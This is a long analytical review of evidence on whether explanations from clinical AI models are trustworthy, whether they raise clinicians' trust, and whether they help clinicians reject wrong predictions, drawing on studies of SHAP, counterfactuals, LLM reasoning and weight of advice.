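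In the Australian ward models, two of the most influential features were length of stay and the number of vital signs staff had recorded, neither of which is a symptom. A senior nurse said in an interview that listing length of stay doesn't add much, because longer stays are already known to carry more risk. Yet an administrative feature came first in more than a third of the boosted-tree model's *correct* alerts. Although it is administrative, the number of recorded vital signs can reflect a colleague's worry, as a lactate order can.

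An implausible explanation can still be a good reason to stop and find out where the pattern comes from, as it was with the asthma pattern, but it does not prove that the prediction is wrong.

### Can current methods vouch for a single decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, made the best-known case against relying on explanations in patient care. They think explanations can be useful for describing how a model behaves in general, but not for judging a single prediction. According to the summary of their argument by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, users often can't tell whether the explanation for a single patient is sensible, so they rely on unjustified intuition instead. *AI-driven analysis by identifying risk factors of VL relapse* also summarizes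 the argument and adds that people may wrongly assume the model reasons as they do.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If a method highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether the model recognized the kidney or something else in the same place. In a patient record, each input has a clear meaning, so a clinician who sees that the model relied on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense. They add that a clinician would have good reason to doubt the model if an explanation showed that it treated some lab results as harmless when the clinician found them worrying.

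That example is convincing, and a conflict like this can make an explanation look different when the model errs. The general claim is weaker, because a clinician can know what a column means without knowing how much weight the model should have given it.

Cinà and colleagues accept that users are prone to confirmation bias, but compare it to the misuse of p-values, which is common and hasn't led researchers to abandon significance tests. They recommend training, which could stop people from reading a counterfactual as treatment advice. But a significance test has a known false-positive rate when its assumptions hold, and nobody has measured how often incorrect predictions come with plausible explanations, so it's unclear what the training would teach clinicians to conclude from a plausible explanation.

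*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes another defence, that simplified accounts can still explain. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out a lot but helps people understand real gases. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and a nurse has no such guide for a SHAP chart.

Ghassemi also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems, according to a report of a talk in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. *Clinical deployment environments* proposes that developers use them for troubleshooting and hospitals use them to manage risk, while acknowledging criticism that they can't yet show whether a recommendation is correct. This proposal puts the same tools to better use more than it rebuts Ghassemi and colleagues, and the asthma case shows that using explanations to audit a whole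 model can work.

But an auditor can find only what they can see and recognize as wrong. Hwang and colleagues imagined a vendor who wants to hide how much a model depends on age and gives an auditor data that has already been processed. The vendor could make age look much less important by choosing the age bands carefully, without retraining the model. The doctored explanations still matched the model's original prediction for at least 88% of people, so checking for that match might not raise suspicion. An auditor therefore needs the raw data and the processing steps as well as the model.

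Finding a dangerous pattern is a strong reason to distrust a model, but finding nothing odd is only a weak reason to trust it. For example, the length-of-stay model had a sensible feature ranking even though it was nearly useless.

**Using a glass-box model.** The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable (glass-box) models instead of black boxes with explanations added. Her reason was that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it, while a less faithful one is wrong about some patients, and the user can't tell which. Thomas Grote, a philosopher at Tübingen, also considers interpretability by design the most promising answer to opaque medical models.

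On tabular data, lower accuracy is often a weak objection to this. *Explainability in action* tested a modern additive model on four tables. Its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was within about three percentage points of the best on every table, and was the best on one. The length of the explanations is a bigger problem. The additive model's explanations had between 8 and 28 features on average, counting only features with at least a tenth of the largest contribution. That was about twice as many as in SHAP's explanations of the random forest. A hospital could show only the top three features, but this would again leave out part of the calculation.

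Faithfulness does make an explanation better evidence. In the earlier case, plausible explanations accompanied 90% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose that half of the time the method instead produces a list unrelated to what the model did, and that 80% of such lists look plausible. Plausible lists then accompany 85% of right predictions and 55% of wrong ones, so seeing one raises the probability that the prediction is right to about 86% instead of 92%. A glass-box model avoids that loss, and a clinician who finds its full explanation odd also knows that the oddness is in the model.

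The model can still be wrong. If the data had no column for lung disease, the model would overestimate the risk of the patient with low saturation as badly as a black box would.

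## Do explanations raise clinicians' trust?

An explanation can raise a clinician's trust in a model even if it is poor evidence that the model is right. Clinicians expect explanations to raise trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights.

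The effect is less consistent when researchers show clinicians actual explanations. Stated trust often rises, usually modestly, but some comparisons show no change. The studies are also hard to compare because they variously measure which chart clinicians like, how much they say they trust the model, and whether they change a decision.

### Asking clinicians whether their trust went up

For each of five patients, Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. After each explanation, participants used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) to rate whether it had increased their trust in the model's predictions. At the end, they answered a similar question about each type of explanation.

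| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that trust increased, after each explanation | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agreement that trust increased, at the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Features re-ranked per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

A score of 1 means "agree somewhat", so the average trust ratings all lie between neutral and mild agreement. Attribution had a small but statistically significant lead in the ratings given after each explanation. Its lead at the end of the survey just missed significance.

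To say whether an explanation raised their trust, participants had to guess how much they would have trusted the prediction without it. The study had no group that rated unexplained predictions, so nobody can check these guesses. Before the cases, participants also rated their trust in clinical machine learning in general, averaging 0.51. That score is not a baseline for the 0.54, which measures agreement that trust had risen rather than a level of trust.

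Dropouts could also have pushed the averages up. Of the 62 people who started the survey, 23 didn't complete it, and those who finished took 48 minutes on average. People who found the explanations tedious may have been more likely to give up.

Other studies word the question differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists questionnaire items on whether participants trust the AI, whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions", and whether they trust a prediction enough to use it in a decision. A clinician could answer yes to one and no to another. One item reads "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results", and someone who trusts the system for a different reason has no good way to answer it.

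The re-ranking measure, which tracks changes to each participant's own top five features, relies less on self-report. Participants re-ranked 0.68 features per explanation on average, so explanations slightly changed how they saw the patient.

Attribution probably had an advantage here because it scores each feature, which makes it easy to copy into a top-five list, while a counterfactual or a rule doesn't rank its features by importance. Participants also saw patient data for only 13 of the model's 55 features, chosen because they appeared in at least one explanation, so they started from a list that the explanations had already narrowed.

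Brown and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve decisions by highlighting important features. Participants' re-ranking shows that the explanations influenced them, but the study had no correct ranking to compare their answers with, so it can't show whether the new rankings were better.

They also recommend offering several types of explanation. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together, and seven of those wanted all three. That is a good reason to make the other types available, but fewer than half of the participants wanted this combination, and most wanted each explanation kept short.

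### Comparisons with and without explanations

A better test is to have clinicians rate the same model with and without an explanation. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* did this and found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the model produced its recommendation. Most of the professionals were already positive about the output alone. Explanations seemed to help slightly when participants were less sure how to proceed, but that result could have been chance (p = 0.056).

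In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians used several versions of a breast cancer decision support system with different levels of explanation. Trust was higher after using the system than before, whichever version they used, but it didn't differ significantly between the first version and any of the others. If the researchers had tested only the most detailed version, they might have credited its explanations with an increase that came from using the system at all, a risk that applies whatever type of data a model uses.

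Clinicians can also find one system easier to understand than another without trusting it more. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* divided 68 clinicians among three written scenarios, each about a different AI tool. Those who read about a triage tool rated it less explainable than the other groups rated theirs (3.92 against 4.47 and 4.54), but ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence that explainability doesn't affect trust, because the study was too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference, and the scenarios varied in more than explainability.

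*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to March 2023. The review screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion, and two found that explanations could either raise or lower trust. The review describes this as a majority showing an increase, although five out of ten is only half.

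Seven of the ten studies were about medical images. The three on tabular data are a thin basis for any conclusion:

- One reported that explanations raised trust in a model of antibiotic resistance, but didn't clearly state how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.
- The other two came from a single team studying cancer prescribing, with 24 and 41 physicians and pharmacists. The effect depended on the type of explanation. Some participants skipped explanations that they found long or redundant, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

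Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias in all ten studies as moderate or worse. The studies also measured different things. One of the imaging studies, for example, used radiologists' confidence scores as a stand-in for trust. Counting the studies that reported increased trust therefore gives only a rough picture.

### How far clinicians move toward the advice

Trust ratings don't show whether clinicians act differently. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured changes in the decisions of 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about a patient, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP explanation, or the result with both SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six written cases, and the researchers varied the order of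 the formats.

The measure was weight of advice, which is 0 if a clinician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 clinicians | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty (senior staff) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
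| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The first row is an estimate from the subgroup averages. By this estimate, SHAP seems to have moved clinicians about 11 percentage points closer to the advice, and the clinical interpretation about another 12. Faculty were the most reluctant to follow a result without an explanation, but with both explanations they moved as far as the residents. Judging from the averages, there seem to have been only about 11 faculty members, so their exact figures could easily have come out differently.

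An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway towards the advice, or that half adopted it completely and half ignored it. Individual weights among the faculty varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in every format.

In the surgical departments, clinicians' average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 25.1 to 29.0 with SHAP and to 30.9 with the clinical interpretation, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences in their weight of advice could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.67). A study that used only the questionnaire would therefore have reported a clear success without evidence that behaviour had changed. The surgical group was small, though, so a real change in behaviour may have gone undetected.

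The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret. Faculty satisfaction with the explanation rose from 15.9 with the result only to 28.6 with SHAP and 31.6 with the interpretation. The result-only format had no explanation to rate, so we can learn little from most of the increase.

It is also unclear what made the clinical interpretation persuasive. A doctor who read that a patient's low hemoglobin and expected blood loss made a transfusion likely might find this convincing as a medical argument without learning anything about the model, and might have been just as persuaded if a colleague had written it. To test this, researchers would need a format with the interpretation but no SHAP chart, and another with the same medical argument but no AI.

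In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians judged AI treatment recommendations, and the way the tool presented its evidence changed how much they said the AI affected their confidence. The researchers suspect that one display did well because it gave evidence for several treatments, not just the top recommendation. That evidence helps a doctor choose a treatment, so the display may have raised clinicians' confidence in their decisions, which isn't the same as trust in the model.

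### Preferred explanations and accepted predictions

In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh compared explanations from a model of risk in pregnancy. In each of the first two cases, 11 preferred a combination of SHAP and fuzzy rules, which allow a value to be partly "high". Only eight chose it in the third and most complex case. All 14 had less than five years' experience, so the result may not apply to senior staff.

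*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora et al., 2025) offers a rare chance to compare what clinicians liked with what they accepted. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases. The models used tabular data on symptoms, lab results, earlier diseases and chest X-ray findings to predict whether each patient needed to be in hospital. For each patient, the clinicians saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree built around that patient's prediction, and an explanation from a Bayesian network.

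SHAP was the favourite overall. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One of the emergency doctors liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts they use in their specialty. Even clinicians who rated the same patients often disagreed about how understandable or useful an explanation was.

The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, the clinicians must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

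This result doesn't show that the explanations caused the problem. No clinician judged the patients without explanations or recorded their own decision before seeing the prediction. Each clinician also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which could have built up their trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic. The clinicians who thought aloud seemed to find the patients with wrong predictions harder to classify, so some may have been borderline cases in which either answer was defensible.

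In this small group, clinicians' attitudes toward AI were a poor guide to how often they agreed with its predictions. The two who called themselves sceptical each agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. Ranking these clinicians by a trust questionnaire could therefore have given a different order from ranking them by agreement.

Patients may prefer different explanations from their doctors. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study using clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the risk to fall, and patients could mistake them for treatment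 advice as easily as physicians could. The causal explanations that both groups valued would need medical evidence beyond what a SHAP chart contains.

### Trust that grows through agreement

Interviews can show how trust develops as a clinician uses a tool. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service in Denmark. The model predicts which of four treatments suits an applicant from questionnaire answers and demographic details. Its screen shows the probability of each treatment, the uncertainty of the prediction, and the features that count for and against it.

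The psychologists tried the tool on invented patients. Kelly and colleagues describe four stages in how the psychologists came to trust it: expecting it to be useful, making sense of it, weighing its uncertainty, and deciding when to rely on it.

The explanations helped with one patient, who had a fear of heights. The psychologists usually look at total questionnaire scores, and this patient's were all low. The explanation pointed to an answer that several psychologists hadn't noticed, in which the patient reported a phobia. They could check the answer in the record themselves, so the explanation gave them a reason to accept the prediction that didn't depend on trusting the model.

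More often, psychologists trusted the model because it reached the same conclusion they did. One said they trusted it more after using it because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me," and added that both might be wrong. This caution was justified because the model was trained on treatments chosen by the clinic's own psychologists, so it should usually agree with them, including when they make a mistake.

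Another psychologist disagreed with part of an explanation but said, "that doesn't make me trust the model less." Kelly and colleagues see this as trust being paused rather than lost. One disagreement is weak evidence against a model, but if agreement raises trust, disagreement should lower it at least a little. Otherwise, clinicians would trust almost any model more the longer they used it.

None of the five was ready to trust the tool with everything. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject applicants or make diagnoses. They also wanted it to read what applicants had written in their own words, which might reveal a risk of suicide. The researchers hadn't shown them how accurate the model was, and some said they would want this evidence before using the tool in practice.

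### When more trust is an improvement

The weight of advice makes it easy to see when moving closer to a model helps. Suppose a clinician's first estimate and the advice are always two units of blood apart. In a share $q$ of cases the advice is exactly right, and in the rest the clinician's first estimate is. If the clinician always moves by the same weight $w$, then:

$$\text{average error} = 2\,[\,q(1-w) + (1-q)\,w\,]$$

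With a weight of 0.50, the average error is one unit of blood whatever the value of $q$. If an explanation raises the weight to 0.73, roughly the increase in the blood-product study, the average error falls to about 0.7 units when the advice is right 80% of the time, but rises to about 1.2 units when it is right only 30% of the time. If a study measured only acceptance, the explanation would look equally successful in both cases.

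A clinician who could always tell right advice from wrong would give right advice a weight of 1 and wrong advice a weight of 0, so their average weight would equal $q$, the share of advice that is right. An average of 0.73 would therefore be too low for a model that was right 90% of the time and far too high for one that was right 30% of the time. Even an average equal to $q$ wouldn't prove that the clinician was following the right advice.

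The blood-product study compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which depends on whether the advice was right. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to determine how much trust would be appropriate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer decisions with 28 health professionals. Showing them high AI confidence scores substantially raised their trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses.

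To show that an explanation has improved trust, researchers would have to report trust separately for right and wrong advice.

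## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions?

On current evidence, explanations do little to help clinicians reject wrong predictions, and they sometimes make those predictions more persuasive. But few of the experiments involve tabular models, and the clearest numbers come from medical students working on written cases.

The ten clinicians in Pavia who accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions might have accepted just as many without explanations. To find out, researchers need people to judge the same cases in three ways:

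- With no AI, which shows how often they go wrong unaided.
- With the AI's prediction alone, which shows what the prediction changes.
- With the prediction and its explanation, which shows what the explanation adds.

A study can answer this question only if some of the predictions are wrong and the results for right and wrong predictions are reported separately. Suppose 100 clinicians judge a patient for whom the AI is wrong. Unaided, 20 of them make the same mistake as the AI. With the prediction alone, 40 do, and with the explanation added, 50 do. The prediction then misled 20 clinicians and the explanation another 10. A study that tested only the prediction with its explanation would find 50 mistakes but couldn't show whether the explanation had helped or harmed. If the prediction alone had led to 60 mistakes, the same 50 would mean that the explanation had helped.

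The unaided group matters because clinicians who agree with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake on their own. Researchers can attach a nonsensical explanation to a correct dose, or a sensible one to an incorrect diagnosis, but only tests with incorrect predictions can show whether explanations help clinicians reject such predictions.

### Choosing drugs and doses

Jacobs and colleagues tested advice on choosing antidepressants, including some deliberately poor recommendations, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). Later papers describe the result in two ways. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, say that explanations didn't stop clinicians from following the poor recommendations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial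 intelligence*, say that explanations of incorrect predictions made treatment decisions worse. The difference matters because explanations that make decisions worse shouldn't be shown at all, whereas ineffective ones only waste screen space. Only a comparison of decisions made with the same bad advice, with and without explanations, can distinguish the two effects.

Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped can't replace that comparison. An earlier study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran et al., 2023), found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

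The 2024 experiment put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. For each patient, they then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could change their doses. The recommendations were invented, and two of the six were unsafe because they involved extreme over- or underdosing. The other four were safe. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked.

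The physicians noticed the unsafe advice. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times per unsafe case, compared with 704 times per safe case. They also rejected unsafe advice more often. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when its advice was unsafe, compared with 0.04 when it was safe. For fluids, however, their final doses were about as close to the unsafe recommendations (155 ml per hour away) as to the safe ones (171 ml per hour away). This doesn't prove that they followed the unsafe fluid advice, since those distances also depend on each physician's initial dose.

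The explanations don't seem to have helped physicians recognize the unsafe advice. Physicians looked at them slightly more often in unsafe cases, an average of 94 times compared with 75, but the sample was too small to show that this difference was real. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't clearly stop anyone from following unsafe advice.

The explanations in this experiment could hardly have helped physicians reject unsafe recommendations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. A real system's explanation might change when its recommendation is bad, but this experiment can't show whether physicians would notice. It also had no group that saw the advice without explanations.

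*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the three-way comparison. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first unaided, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Three specialists set the reference doses.

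| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The AI's dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. Only the combined reduction was statistically significant. Although the two reductions were about equal, He and colleagues conclude that the plain dose contributed little and that explanations may be "indispensable" in some settings. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the rounds were in a fixed order and used the same 40 patients.

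The main results don't separate good AI doses from bad ones, so they can't show whether the explanations helped anyone reject a bad dose. A smaller test with ten patients kept the AI's doses but shuffled the explanations, so that features appeared with the wrong contributions. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among junior clinicians. This shows that clinicians read the explanations and that nonsensical ones can confuse them, but not that a good explanation would have helped them recognize a wrong dose.

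The way the team built its explanations could even make wrong predictions harder to reject. The team used an attribution method that also scores pairs of features, and added constraints to make the scores agree with medical knowledge. Specialists kept reviewing the results until they were satisfied. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone from 6 units to 3 and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The team judged this to be wrong and added a constraint, after which the explanation showed the combination raising the dose.

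The constraints changed the explanation but not the insulin model. If the model really did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation was the faithful one. It would have given a doctor good grounds to reject the recommendation, while the revised explanation would have hidden the fault.

### An experiment with 257 medical students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report separate results for right and wrong advice, with and without explanations. The advice came from ChatGPT-4o and the cases were written descriptions, so the results are evidence about structured diagnosis problems rather than tabular risk models. The participants were fourth- to sixth-year students at a Chinese medical school.

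Each student worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw the AI's advice, and divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the advice as either a single diagnosis or a set of probabilities, with or without a short clinical rationale. The AI was right 73.4% of the time.

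The paper's abstract reports that explanations raised students' accuracy, meaning the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis, by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. The paper is a draft and its figures are inconsistent, though the direction of each change is the same throughout. In the main results table, accuracy rises from 87.4% to 93.7% (+6.3) with right advice and falls from 14.3% to 9.4% (−4.9) with wrong advice. Elsewhere the paper gives changes of +6.0 and −4.4.

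The harm was greatest for students who had started with the right answer:

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the third row, the students initially gave the correct diagnosis a probability of about 80%. Wrong advice from the AI lowered this to 36% without an explanation and to 21% with one. Most of the drop came from the advice itself, but the explanation, which might have helped the students spot the error, lowered the probability further.

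The researchers also estimated how accurate students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives each of the five diagnoses a probability of 20%, and the AI then picks one. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the student should raise that diagnosis to 73% under Bayes' rule. A student who raises it to 88% is treating the AI as 88% accurate. By this measure, explanations raised the AI's apparent accuracy from 84% to 88% when it was right, and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. These nearly equal increases suggest that the explanations made the AI more convincing without making students better at judging when to trust it.

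The Bayes argument about plausible explanations predicts this if right and wrong advice come with equally plausible reasons. Khanna and colleagues say that the explanations for right and wrong answers didn't differ much in richness of content.

When the AI was wrong and gave its advice as probabilities, explanations still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 6.6 points. When it gave a single diagnosis instead, the drop was 3.1 points, which could have been chance.

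### How often the AI has to be right

As with the blood-product advice, the average effect of an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Call the gain from an explanation $g$ when the AI is right and the loss $l$ when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, then:

$$\text{average effect} = qg - (1-q)l$$

The average effect is zero when the AI's accuracy is $q = l/(g+l)$, where $g$ is the gain when the AI is right and $l$ is the loss when it is wrong. With the abstract's figures, the break-even accuracy is 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6), or about 52%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 73.4%, the average effect would be a gain of 1.9 points. The draft reports a net gain of 3.2 points, which matches its other figures for the gain and loss (+6.0 and −4.4) but not those in its abstract.

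| Figures used | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% |
| Main results table | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Adjusted estimates | 6.0 | 4.4 | 42% |
| Least accurate quarter of students | 5.2 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Most accurate quarter of students | 4.2 | 10.0 | 70% |

These percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 8.5 points for the adjusted gain and from 0.3 to 8.6 points for the adjusted loss. The break-even point could be anywhere from about 3% to 70% if we combine the extremes of the two intervals. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations helped on average with an AI that was right 73% of the time, but it gives only a rough idea of the accuracy below which they would start to do harm.

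A hospital that looked only at the average gain would also miss the harm explanations can do when the AI is wrong. At 73.4% accuracy, the AI gives wrong advice in about 27 of every 100 cases, and students did worse on those cases with the explanation than without it.

The calculation values a point of accuracy equally in every case. On the abstract's figures, the average gain becomes a loss if a point of accuracy lost to a wrong diagnosis does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a point gained does good.

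The result could be quite different on a hospital ward, because the model was right on most of the exam questions, while only 14.2% of eCARTv5's high-risk alerts precede deterioration within a day. If explanations affected nurses' responses to true and false alerts as they affected students' responses to correct and incorrect predictions, they would reduce nurses' accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. Nobody has tested this, and deciding whether to look in on a patient is very different from choosing among five diagnoses.

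Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. In their simulation, this covers 45% of cases, and the AI is right in 91% of them. The AI would then be right in about 59% of the remaining cases, which is still above the 52% break-even point. If explanations have the same effects in those cases, hiding them would slightly lower average accuracy. Khanna and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that the policy keeps 90% of the benefit of explaining right answers, although only about 56% of right answers would come with an explanation. Hiding explanations in uncertain cases might still be worthwhile to avoid making wrong answers more persuasive, even if it lowers average accuracy.

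### Indirect evidence from images and language models

The remaining experiments used medical images, and some used explanations written by a language model. These experiments are indirect evidence about tabular models, because a heat map on an X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning may persuade people differently from a list of lab values.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians deliberately biased predictions about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, along with the patients' chest X-rays. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray that each prediction was based on didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

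*Fool Me Once?* (2024) separated errors in the prediction from errors in the explanation. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with one of three types of explanation and some with none. Explanations helped when their quality matched the prediction's. People did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many mistakes, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

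Given that second result, making explanations more accurate may not be enough to make them safe. An explanation can correctly describe what is visible on an X-ray and still accompany the wrong diagnosis.

Results may also depend on the format of the explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

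Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI tell a different story:

| Format | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
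|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step argument | 91% to 94% | 30% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the single diagnosis, but they agreed more often with right ones. They also got slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The benefit of the step-by-step argument over the single diagnosis remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it wasn't significant when they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

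The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on whether the step-by-step argument was sound. They agreed with correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the argument contained errors and 91% of the time when it didn't.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is the most surprising, because such a list resembles how doctors normally work. Radiologists agreed with its first entry in most of the cases where that entry was wrong. Perhaps a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. The gap between formats is too large to be explained by chance differences between radiologists, but each format had few wrong cases (four for the step-by-step argument and seven for the list), and they weren't all the same cases. A few unusually tempting wrong answers could account for part of the gap.

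Some evidence also favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that gave clinicians both right and wrong AI advice. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall performance, defined as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review also lists this study among those in which reliance on the AI sometimes led to over-reliance or bias. Since the overall score combines acceptance and rejection, it could rise because clinicians accepted more right advice, even if they rejected no more wrong advice.

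### Are experienced clinicians harder to mislead?

Experience might help clinicians reject wrong predictions, because it gives them more knowledge to check an explanation against. The largest experiment on this, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

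Members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Seeing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the written explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. The explanation therefore raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The heat maps and similar images had smaller effects in the same directions.

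The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease themselves from a photograph. According to the abstract of the December 2025 preprint, experienced physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports only that the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. That is a weaker claim than the preprint's, but the main conclusion in both is that wrong advice didn't mislead physicians the way it misled the public.

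The physicians' steady accuracy when the AI was wrong isn't strong evidence that they resisted its advice, because they had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. About 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, and each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, for a total of roughly 95 decisions per type. At their unaided rate, they would have got about 11 of those right, so bad advice could have spoiled only about 11 diagnoses.

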